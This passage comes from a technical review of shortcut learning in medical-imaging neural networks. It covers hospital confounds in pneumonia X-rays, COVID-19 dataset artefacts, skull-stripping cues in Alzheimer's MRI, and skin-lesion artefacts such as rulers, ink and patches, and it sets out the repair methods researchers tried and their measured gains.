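Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

Anyone who pools the NIH and Mount Sinai images therefore creates a strong shortcut. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and computes nothing else. Let p be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and q the share of pneumonia-free images that come from NIH. The model ranks a pair correctly when the case is from Mount Sinai and the other image from NIH. Pairs from a single hospital are ties, which count as half, so

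$$\text{AUC}=pq+\tfrac12\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big]=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

In the full data, p is 0.915 and q is 0.799, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images without using any information about the patients' lungs.

They then trained three networks and tested each on every source. The table gives the AUC:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
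|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on its internal test and 0.815 at Indiana. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data, so its high internal score came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A developer could have discovered this by splitting the internal test results by hospital, without new data or access to the network.

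The pooled network's score dropped to 0.815 at Indiana, but this was still the highest of the three networks. With only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 95% intervals are wide (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai one), so the ranking is uncertain. There is no sign that pooling made the network worse for Indiana's patients, but it did make the internal score a much poorer guide to how well the network would do elsewhere.

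### What the activation maps contributed

The study includes heatmaps that highlight a small metal marker, which technicians place at the corner of the field of view to tell left from right. These heatmaps do not come from the pneumonia network. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. They drew class activation maps for this second network, using the 7-by-7 grid of its last feature maps. For each cell (i, j) they calculated the probability of NIH from that cell alone:

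$$P_{ij}(\text{NIH})=\frac{e^{Y_{ij}^{\text{NIH}}}}{\sum_h e^{Y_{ij}^{h}}}$$

where Y^h_ij is the evidence for hospital h in that cell.

Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells identified NIH with at least 95% certainty, with a range of 21 to 49. The marker stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average evidence from each map. Covering the marker would probably have left the hospital easy to recognise from the rest of the image, for example from traces of the scanner or image compression. The count may exaggerate how widespread these traces are, since each cell in a late layer also receives information from neighbouring parts of the image, so some cells may have responded to a marker outside their own square.

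The maps show that a network can recognise the hospital, and roughly which parts of the scan it can use to do so. They can't show that the pneumonia network used this information, but the AUCs provide evidence that it did.

A trained network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as another shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

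Inspection played a larger role in Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which shows heatmaps for a network that diagnoses disease. Each cell's value is the logarithm of the ratio between the disease probability based on that cell and the average probability in the population. On one X-ray of an enlarged heart, the network used the heart but also the printed word "PORTABLE" and the marker beside it. It gave one X-ray with pneumonia a 5% probability of the disease, which put the image in the top 2.5% of the dataset. The strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the frame, while two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung counted against it.

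Staff take portable X-rays of patients who are too ill to get up, so the word "PORTABLE" predicts disease. But the evidence that the model used the word is a handful of selected images, and the post does not report whether erasing it changed the prediction. The NIH dataset doesn't record which scans were portable, so Zech could not compare accuracy with and without the cue. The case is therefore incomplete, because inspection suggested a shortcut but no test confirmed it.

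### Equal prevalence as a repair

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall prevalence of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC (95% interval) |
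|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal scores are explained by how well the hospital alone separates cases from healthy patients. In the first cohort, 99% of the cases come from Mount Sinai and 52.6% of the healthy patients from NIH, so sorting patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.758. When prevalence is the same at both hospitals, sorting this way gives an AUC of 0.5, and the network gains nothing by recognising the hospital.

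Balancing the first cohort therefore lowers the internal AUC by 0.160 and raises the Indiana AUC by 0.091. A developer who chose between these networks on the internal test would pick the one that did worst at Indiana. The size of the external gain is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and the significance tests Zech and colleagues report compare each network's internal and external scores, not different networks' Indiana scores. A real effect is more plausible because, across all five cohorts, the Indiana score falls as the imbalance grows, whichever hospital has the extra cases.

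Balancing also meant discarding most of the images and pneumonia cases, which may have hurt performance more than removing the shortcut helped. The best balanced network scored 0.732 at Indiana, while the unrepaired network trained on the full pooled data scored 0.815. The intervals again overlap, but these figures give a developer no reason to deploy the balanced network.

The repair required knowing only where each training image came from and whether it was labeled as pneumonia. Someone could have found the imbalance with a spreadsheet before training began. This is a strong reason not to treat the pneumonia study as a success for looking inside models, though writers on interpretability could easily see the picture of the metal marker that way.

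### Training a network to ignore the view

In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) developed a repair that keeps all the data, for a different cue, the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam enters through the back in a standard scan, but usually through the chest with a portable machine. The direction changes the apparent size of the organs, and portable machines may also print text on the image.

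Portable scans, which are taken front to back, normally show disease more often than back-to-front scans. The reverse was true in CheXpert, the Stanford dataset that Janizek and colleagues used for training, where 2.1% of front-to-back images and 3.9% of back-to-front images were labeled as pneumonia. A network that learned this association would be relying on a pattern that is reversed at most other hospitals.

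Equalising the prevalence would have meant deleting 77,117 images, more than a third of the training data. Janizek and colleagues instead trained two networks against each other. The classifier f produces a pneumonia score s from image x, and a small second network g, the adversary, tries to guess the view v from that score alone. The classifier then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_f(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\log p_g(v\mid s)\big]$$

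The first term penalises wrong diagnoses, as in ordinary training. The second is high when the adversary predicts the view correctly, so the classifier lowers its loss by producing scores that reveal less about the view. In each training cycle, the adversary goes through the whole training set while the classifier is frozen, then the classifier takes one step on a small batch. The cycle repeats until the score no longer depends on the view.

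The two terms partly conflict. In these data, pneumonia labels are nearly twice as common in one view as in the other, so even a perfect classifier's scores would carry some information about the view. The weight λ, which Janizek and colleagues set to 1, determines how much accuracy the classifier loses on the training distribution.

Janizek and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training, training on the data left after deletion, training on resampled data, and training with the view as an extra input, which they replaced with its average at test time. The resampling drew each image in proportion to P(y)/P(y|v), so images whose label was rare for their view appeared more often. They report that adversarial training beat all of these methods on MIMIC-CXR, an external dataset of 249,995 frontal X-rays, none of which they had used in training.

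Janizek and colleagues chose the X-ray view from a diagram of how disease affects which scanner a patient gets, not by inspecting the model's internals. Radiologists already knew about the connection. Their proposed diagnostic also tests outputs. If someone can predict the view from a finished model's scores, the model may depend on it. Janizek and colleagues also describe a hip-fracture classifier whose shortcuts other researchers had exposed by rebalancing the test set for variables such as age and scanner model. On the rebalanced set, the classifier did no better than guessing.

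### COVID-19 from one source, healthy lungs from another

In early 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few positive images. Many took their positives from one collection and their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the collections matched the label in every image, and a model could use it as a shortcut. These datasets had no minority group of images that broke the pattern, so developers could not use them to compute worst-group accuracy.

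In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset of this kind and a second one that they expected to be cleaner because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and used the other for external testing.

| | Positive images | Negative images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
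| Dataset I | 408, from publications and websites | 112,120, from NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the region | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

On the external test, the first network lost 47% of its performance above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the second lost 60%. Drawing both classes from one region had not helped. The positive and negative images still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

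DeGrave and colleagues examined the networks only after this failure. They used expected gradients, an attribution method that compares the image x with many reference images x′:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the straight line from x′ to x. The formula resembles gradient-times-input, except that it averages the gradient over many points and compares each pixel with a reference instead of zero. The references were COVID-negative training images.

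The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, which differed in style between the two classes. They also highlighted arrows drawn on figures in medical papers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive X-ray, the heatmap was most intense in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

For their second technique, DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse, with a penalty if a round trip did not return the original image. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, consistent with the presence or absence of disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the images. They had no access to the classifier during training, so the changes they made are evidence about the datasets. The researchers then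 gave the converted images to the classifier, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They concluded that the conversions had altered most of the features the classifier used. The changed classifications don't establish this, because the test can't separate the effect of cloudier lungs from that of a different marker.

The best evidence comes from editing the images directly. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. This means the predicted odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million, respectively. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, none lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders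 to the top corners of the image, where positive patients' shoulders tended to be, raised the log odds by 6.57.

The 2020 preprint includes three changes to the model or the labels, each meant to test another explanation for the failure:

| Change | Effect on the gap between internal and external AUC |
|---|---|
| Simpler models | No improvement |
| Predicting COVID-19 alone instead of 15 conditions together | No improvement |
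| In the Spanish data, counting as positive only images on which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 | Gap persisted |

None of these targeted the markers or the borders, and the preprint does not report a repaired model. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images of both classes in the same way, in conditions that match the hospitals where the system will be used. Inspection identified several cues, and intervention on a few images confirmed two of them, but the external test had already shown that the networks were unusable. Knowing where the images came from would have been reason enough to distrust the internal scores.

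### Can an external test miss a shortcut?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that an external test is not enough, because a shortcut that works at both hospitals raises both scores. Their main example is the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. The experiment with the shoulders suggests that the network used it. They also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam. These networks stayed accurate at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either feature as a shortcut in both places. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance.

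In principle, testing a network at a second hospital, or even a tenth, might not reveal a shortcut that works at all of them. Zech's example of the portable scanner could be such a shortcut, since doctors everywhere use portable machines for the sickest patients. Zech and colleagues also give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could score well at every hospital whose images include treated patients, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

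The quantitative claim is weaker. About half of the first network's performance did not transfer, and DeGrave and colleagues infer that shared shortcuts account for some of the performance that did. But they did not measure how much of the external AUC of 0.76 depended on positioning, sex or beam direction. In their own experiments, both networks also clearly failed the external test.

Testing can also find shared shortcuts if the records identify the cue. For example, testers can measure accuracy on portable scans alone, or leave out patients who already had a chest tube. Inspection is more useful when nobody recorded the cue, as with the portable scans in the NIH dataset, but none of the X-ray studies here found a cue that way, fixed the problem and measured the result.

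### Cues that heatmaps cannot locate

Shortcuts can remain in X-rays even after they are cropped to the lungs to remove markers and printed text. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) attributes this finding to earlier researchers. A reassuring heatmap does not rule out shortcuts either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classification. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that their network used areas radiologists considered important, but the experiments still revealed a dataset bias.

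Zhang and colleagues suspected that models were using contrast and sharpness as shortcuts, since both vary with the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Both also affect every part of the image, including the diseased part, so even when a heatmap correctly highlights the lungs, the model may be relying on their sharpness rather than signs of disease.

To address this, they examined the dataset before training a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, split them at random into two halves and changed the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, the network could only learn sharpness. They trained a second network to detect changes in contrast in the same way, and called both networks shortcut detectives. Before using them, they checked that each scored close to 0.5 on a COVID-19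 dataset they believed to be free of the shortcut, and close to 1.0 after they added the shortcut to it.

If a detective can separate positive from negative patients in a new dataset, the two classes differ in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, a public collection popular with computer scientists, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On three datasets from medical institutions, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues interpreted these results as no shortcut.

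They then trained one diagnostic network on COVIDx and one on images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The Henry Ford dataset, which they had believed to be clean, had positive and negative patients from the same hospitals and the same months of 2020. The two training sets were similar in size.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (multi-institution) |
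|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The network with the unimpressive internal score scored 0.17 to 0.18 higher on all three external datasets. This is the largest external difference among the X-ray studies in this section, and it is based on many more positive cases than the Indiana results. It came from better data collection, without any inspection of a diagnostic model. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to contrast and sharpness, because the COVIDx and Henry Ford images also differ in their patients, sources and labels. Correcting the contrast and sharpness of COVIDx and retraining would have separated these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

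Collecting images from many hospitals doesn't guarantee the same result. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten published designs trained on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospital centres. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a hospital in Granada, Spain. Harkness and colleagues had labelled all training images from before 2019 as negative, so the models could have used anything that dated an image as a shortcut. But the Granada images also differed in ways unrelated to shortcuts. They had been selected and cropped by hand, and 76 of the 426 positive patients had no visible signs of COVID-19 in their x-rays.

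### The outline of the brain in Alzheimer's scans

Relevance maps played a larger part in a series of brain magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) studies from Graz, Austria. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), Tinauer, Heber and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease relied on parts of the image outside the brain. They proposed computing relevance maps during training and using them to guide the network.

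Many researchers remove the skull from brain MRI images beforehand, leaving the brain on an empty background so that a model can't use anything outside it. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that this step introduces a new cue, because the software has to draw a sharp boundary around the brain.

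They selected 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and prepared them in eight ways. Half of the versions showed the whole head and half only the brain. Within each half, one version kept the shades of grey, while the other three turned every point black or white at a different brightness threshold, which removes the texture of the tissue. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each version, with different splits of the data and different starting weights. The table gives the mean test accuracy:

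| | Shades of grey | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 62.5% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 81.6% |

With the skull removed, deleting the texture lowered performance by at most 3.5 points, so the networks needed little more than shapes. The study's preprint, *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025), describes layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps that suggest which shapes mattered, with relevance concentrated at the boundary of the tissue. Heatmaps from the grey version without a skull correlated much more strongly with those from the three black-and-white versions without a skull (0.51 to 0.58) than with those from the whole-head versions (0.08 to 0.23).

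Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but whether it is one depends on what the boundary represents. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline may contain real evidence of the disease. The preprint lists both shrinkage and traces of skull removal among the features the networks used. The results from whole-head images at the high threshold also complicate the argument, because those networks reached 78.0% without any artificial boundary. According to the preprint, they drew on the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, where doctors look for the disease.

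It could help settle the question to alter the boundary and check whether a trained network changes its diagnosis, for example by drawing the outline with different software or by adding and removing a thin layer at its edge. Tinauer and colleagues instead trained new networks for each kind of image, which shows what information is sufficient for a network but not how a particular network would respond to a changed outline. Neither version of the 2025 study reports a repaired model. Leaving the skull in would be a poor repair, because it lowered accuracy on the grey images by more than ten points and would again let a network use what lies outside the brain.

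## Skin-lesion images: rulers, surgical ink and coloured patches

Networks that classify skin lesions have used rulers, surgical ink and coloured plasters as shortcuts. The outline of a brain may contain real evidence of Alzheimer's disease, but a ruler beside a mole is not evidence about the mole's cells, although it may mean that a doctor was worried enough to measure it. Two research groups tried to train networks that ignore such cues.

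### Where the ruler story comes from

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) presented a network that performed about as well as dermatologists. Popular retellings often cite this *Nature* paper as the source of the ruler story, and add that the team discovered it had built a ruler detector by accident. The usual scholarly reference is a later letter, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), which replied to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. Three of the letter's five authors had also worked on the *Nature* paper, which probably explains the confusion.

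One of the three, the dermatologist Roberto Novoa, said in a Dermatology Times interview, *The artificial brain as doctor*, that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the image contained a ruler, because images with rulers in the team's dataset were more often malignant. He gave this as a small example of how bias in a dataset gets into an algorithm's results. He didn't explain how the team had noticed it, and he didn't mention heatmaps or a repaired network. Someone with a list of the images that contain rulers could have found the problem without looking inside the network, by comparing its answers and the true diagnoses for images with and without rulers.

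Novoa said only that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant on average, which is a much weaker claim than that the network was merely a ruler detector. Suppose a model ranks every image with a ruler above every image without one and uses no other information. If p is the share of malignant images with a ruler and q the share of benign images without one, its AUC is (p + q)/2, by the same reasoning as for the two hospitals in the pneumonia study. The Stanford network had an AUC of at least 0.91 on each of its three tasks. To reach 0.91 with rulers alone, p and q would have to add up to 1.82, for example with rulers in 91% of the malignant test images and 9% of the benign ones.

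### Scale bars and surgical ink

Winkler, Sies and Fink later tested the ruler cue on a different network by superimposing scale bars on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held close to the skin. Without scale bars, the network's AUC was 0.953. Adding them didn't significantly change its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detected. But four of the scale bars reduced its specificity, the share of benign lesions it didn't classify as melanomas, to between 0% and 43.9%.

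Only two scale bars significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. The AUC depends on how the network ranks lesions, whereas specificity also depends on the score threshold for reporting a melanoma. Where specificity fell but the AUC changed little, the bar must have raised the scores of both benign and malignant lesions. A developer who checked only sensitivity or only the AUC could therefore have missed the fault.

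Winkler's group had already found a similar effect with surgical ink in 2019 by comparing images of 130 skin lesions with and without ink markings. Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and increased the false-positive rate for benign moles by about 40%. A false positive can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

In both studies, the researchers changed the images and measured the outputs, so the evidence for the shortcut comes from testing. Winkler and colleagues advised keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for a network, but allowed scale bars if developers take specific measures against the effect. Changing how doctors take photographs takes little effort, but the network still relies on the cue and will fail whenever someone forgets the advice.

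### The patches beside benign lesions

The coloured plasters that Anders and colleagues studied in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive are a more extreme cue, appearing in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 images from the archive whose diagnosis was certain, of which 2,282 were malignant. A model that only detected plasters, and labelled every image without one as malignant, would flag all of the malignant images and about half of the benign ones, for an AUC of about 0.75.

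Their repair, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the network gives weight to a region that people have marked as irrelevant. Contextual decomposition is an attribution method. It splits the network's output g(x), before conversion to probabilities, into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder γ:

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

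The method carries both parts forward through the network one layer at a time. In a linear model without a constant term, β would be the sum of w_i x_i over the chosen pixels. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c\;+\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S})-\mathrm{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy over images i and classes c. In the second, S is a marked group of pixels, expl is the importance that people think it should have (zero for a patch), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Rieger and colleagues convert the β scores to the scale of probabilities before comparing them with expl.

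Earlier methods penalised gradients, which meant computing the gradient of a gradient during training and using much more memory. Contextual decomposition needs only a forward pass, so the penalty works with ordinary training. It also lets developers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last ones, as Rieger and colleagues did with VGG-16.

To find the patches, the researchers divided each image into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved them from outlining the patches by hand, but on darker skin the same rule could mark healthy skin as a patch and train the network to ignore it.

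They tested the networks on all held-out images and on those without patches. Besides the AUC, they report the F1 score, which combines the share of melanomas and other cancers detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
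| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On images without patches, CDEP raised AUC by 0.02 over ordinary training. Leaving the patch images out of training, which takes one line of code once someone has identified them, raised it by 0.01. The remaining difference of 0.01 is not much larger than the variation between runs (Rieger and colleagues report a standard deviation of up to 0.006). The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence about that method, because memory limits forced them to train it with small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

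All the networks had a higher AUC on the full test set than on images without patches, but this doesn't show how much they relied on patches. About half of the benign images have a patch, so the AUC on all images is roughly the mean of the AUC for malignant against patched benign images and the AUC for malignant against unpatched benign images. For the network trained without patch images, the AUC was 0.93 on all images and 0.88 on those without patches, which implies about 0.98 for malignant against patched benign images. That network had never learned that patches mean "benign", yet it ranked nearly all the malignant lesions above the patched benign ones. Either these benign lesions were easy to recognise, or an unfamiliar patch happened to lower the cancer score.

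The dangerous case would be a melanoma photographed beside a patch. The archive has no such image, so neither test set could measure how often the networks would miss such a melanoma. Anders and colleagues came closer to measuring this, but only by simulating plasters in a network's activations.

Rieger and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps, in which the patches received less weight after the repair. Training had penalised scores from a different attribution method, so the heatmaps are better evidence than those scores would have been. Some patches close to skin colour kept more of their weight. The researchers suggest that such patches are harder for the network to identify, though their colour rule may also have failed to mark them. Anders and colleagues doubt that such penalties can guarantee a repair. They cite work showing that training can change a model's attribution maps almost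 arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. A network could in principle learn to satisfy the penalty and still use the patches.

### When the penalty works best

Rieger and colleagues also tried CDEP on data in which they, or earlier researchers, had planted a cue. The table shows accuracy on test data where the cue no longer helps:

| Planted cue | Ordinary training | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
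| Grey patch in a corner of a handwritten digit | 60.1% | 97.2% |
| Colour of a handwritten digit | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| The word "text" or "video" in a film review | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "The" or "a" in a film review | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "He" or "she" in a film review | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The grey patch is always in a corner and never touches the digit, and two gradient-based penalties stopped the model from relying on it just as well. The colour covers the same pixels as the digit, so there is no separate region to penalise. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of individual pixels, which show colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from almost zero to 31.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradient-based penalties never did better than guessing.

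The coloured patches in the ISIC archive are usually separate from the lesion, like the grey corner patch, while hair, gel bubbles and ink often lie across it.

### Seven artefacts and a small gain

*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) dealt with a wider range of cues. It started from an earlier study by the same group, *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), which removed more and more medical information from the images and measured how well networks performed. In the most drastic test, a black box covered the lesion and at least 70% of the image, and the network still did better than benchmarks for human specialists.

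To find out how much of this came from the background, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. They then trained and tested new networks on images from ISIC:

| Lesion | AUC, original background | AUC, average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Under a black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Under a box covering at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

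In the last row, removing the background eliminated more than half of the performance above guessing. The rest probably came from the size and position of the box, since the networks trained on boxed images relied heavily on the lesion's size and position. Doctors consider a lesion's size, but photographers don't use a standard distance, so size in the image is a poor guide to size on the skin.

An external test would not have exposed the problem. The network trained on ISIC images with the largest box scored 0.715 on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 0.711 on ISIC. Whatever it used instead of the lesion was present in both collections.

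Bissoto and colleagues then recorded by hand which of seven artefacts (dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches) appeared in each of 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images. Networks trained to detect these artefacts did so easily, with AUCs from 0.853 to 0.982 on ISIC. But no artefact correlated more than modestly with the diagnosis.

For the repair, they used Learning Not to Learn, a method from other researchers that resembles the adversarial training of Janizek and colleagues but acts on activations inside the network instead of its final score. The early layers feed one classifier for the diagnosis and seven small ones, each of which detects one artefact. The small classifiers learn normally, while the early layers receive their gradients with the sign reversed:

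$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{diagnosis}}}{\partial\theta}-0.3\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{\partial \mathcal L_k}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the early layers, η for the step size and 𝓛_k for the error in detecting artefact k. Each step improves the diagnosis and makes the artefacts harder to detect.

To measure the effect, the researchers built what they call trap sets. They exaggerated the correlations between artefacts and diagnosis in the training images and reversed them in the test images, so a network that relies on the artefacts does badly. They also tested on unaltered Atlas images, both dermoscopic and clinical (ordinary photographs of the skin). For ResNet18, the smaller of their networks, the AUCs were as follows:

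| ResNet18 | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | Not reported |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

On the trap test, the repair only raised the network from worse than chance to about chance. Replacing the background did better there, but slightly worse on the dermoscopic Atlas images. Learning Not to Learn gained 0.038 on the dermoscopic Atlas images and 0.024 on the clinical ones, though the clinical gain is no larger than the variation between data splits.

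Bissoto and colleagues emphasise a larger gain on clinical images, from 0.634 to 0.701. They compare a repaired ResNet152 with an unrepaired Inception network, so the difference in architecture may account for part of the gain. The two networks scored almost the same on dermoscopic images.

Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods are not ready to solve the problem, while Rieger and colleagues presented CDEP as a success. Their gains were similar despite the difference in tone. CDEP raised the score by 0.02 on images from the archive used in training, and Learning Not to Learn raised it slightly more on images from another collection. But Bissoto and colleagues also ran the trap test, in which a real repair should have made a large difference.

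### Why removing the artefacts gained so little

One possible reason is that the main problem lay outside the seven artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues think the networks probably used subtler traces, such as differences in cameras or procedures that people can't see. Learning Not to Learn removes only labelled cues. The researchers also suggest that networks may combine many weak correlations into a strong one.

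Evidence is mixed on how strongly these artefacts correlate with lesion type. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who found that black frames and ruler marks correlated strongly with the type of lesion. A cue with a low correlation can still be a serious shortcut, because the coefficient also depends on how common the cue is. In the images that Rieger and colleagues used, every image with a patch showed a benign lesion, but the correlation between patches and malignancy is only about −0.31. If patches had appeared in 5% of the images, all of them benign, the correlation would be about −0.08, but a network could still classify every patched image as benign without examining the lesion.

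The artefacts may also share features with the disease. Bissoto and colleagues had trouble with heatmaps because guided backpropagation did not work on their complex network and Grad-CAM was too coarse. Instead, they chose images with a suspicious artefact and looked for the other images with the most similar activations. The network trained on whole images responded to oval silhouettes, which can come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion, rather than grouping images by type of artefact. Training the early layers to ignore such a shape would remove evidence about the lesion along with the artefacts.

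The researchers tried using 25,331 ISIC images with artefact labels from their own detectors, attaching the artefact classifiers at different depths, and making those classifiers deeper. None of these changes improved the results.

### The skin-lesion cases on the five links

| Case | Found by inspection | Confirmed by intervention | Repaired | Gain where the shortcut fails | Testing unlikely to find it as cheaply |
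|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers, Stanford network | Not reported | No | No | No | No |
| Scale bars | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Surgical ink | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coloured patches | No, known before | In activations only, by Anders and colleagues | Yes | Not measured; small gain without patches | No |
| Seven artefacts | No, chosen in advance | Only for the background as a whole | Partly | Small | No |
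| Oval silhouettes | Yes | No | No | No | Probably |

Rulers, ink marks and coloured patches are easy to see in the photographs, and a tester can add one to an image within minutes. But a tester who added them one at a time would have had little reason to suspect that the network treated several of these artefacts, and some lesions, as the same oval shape. Bissoto and colleagues found this by comparing activations for a few images they had picked themselves. Drawing plain ovals on images of benign lesions would show whether the shape also changes the diagnosis.

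## Models built to be readable: the asthma rule and sparse final layers

Researchers have to examine an image network after training to find out what it relies on, usually through indirect evidence such as a heatmap. Other models are simple enough that people can read the whole calculation. The best-known argument for using them comes from a mid-1990s medical project whose members rejected their most accurate model because nobody could read it.

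### The asthma rule

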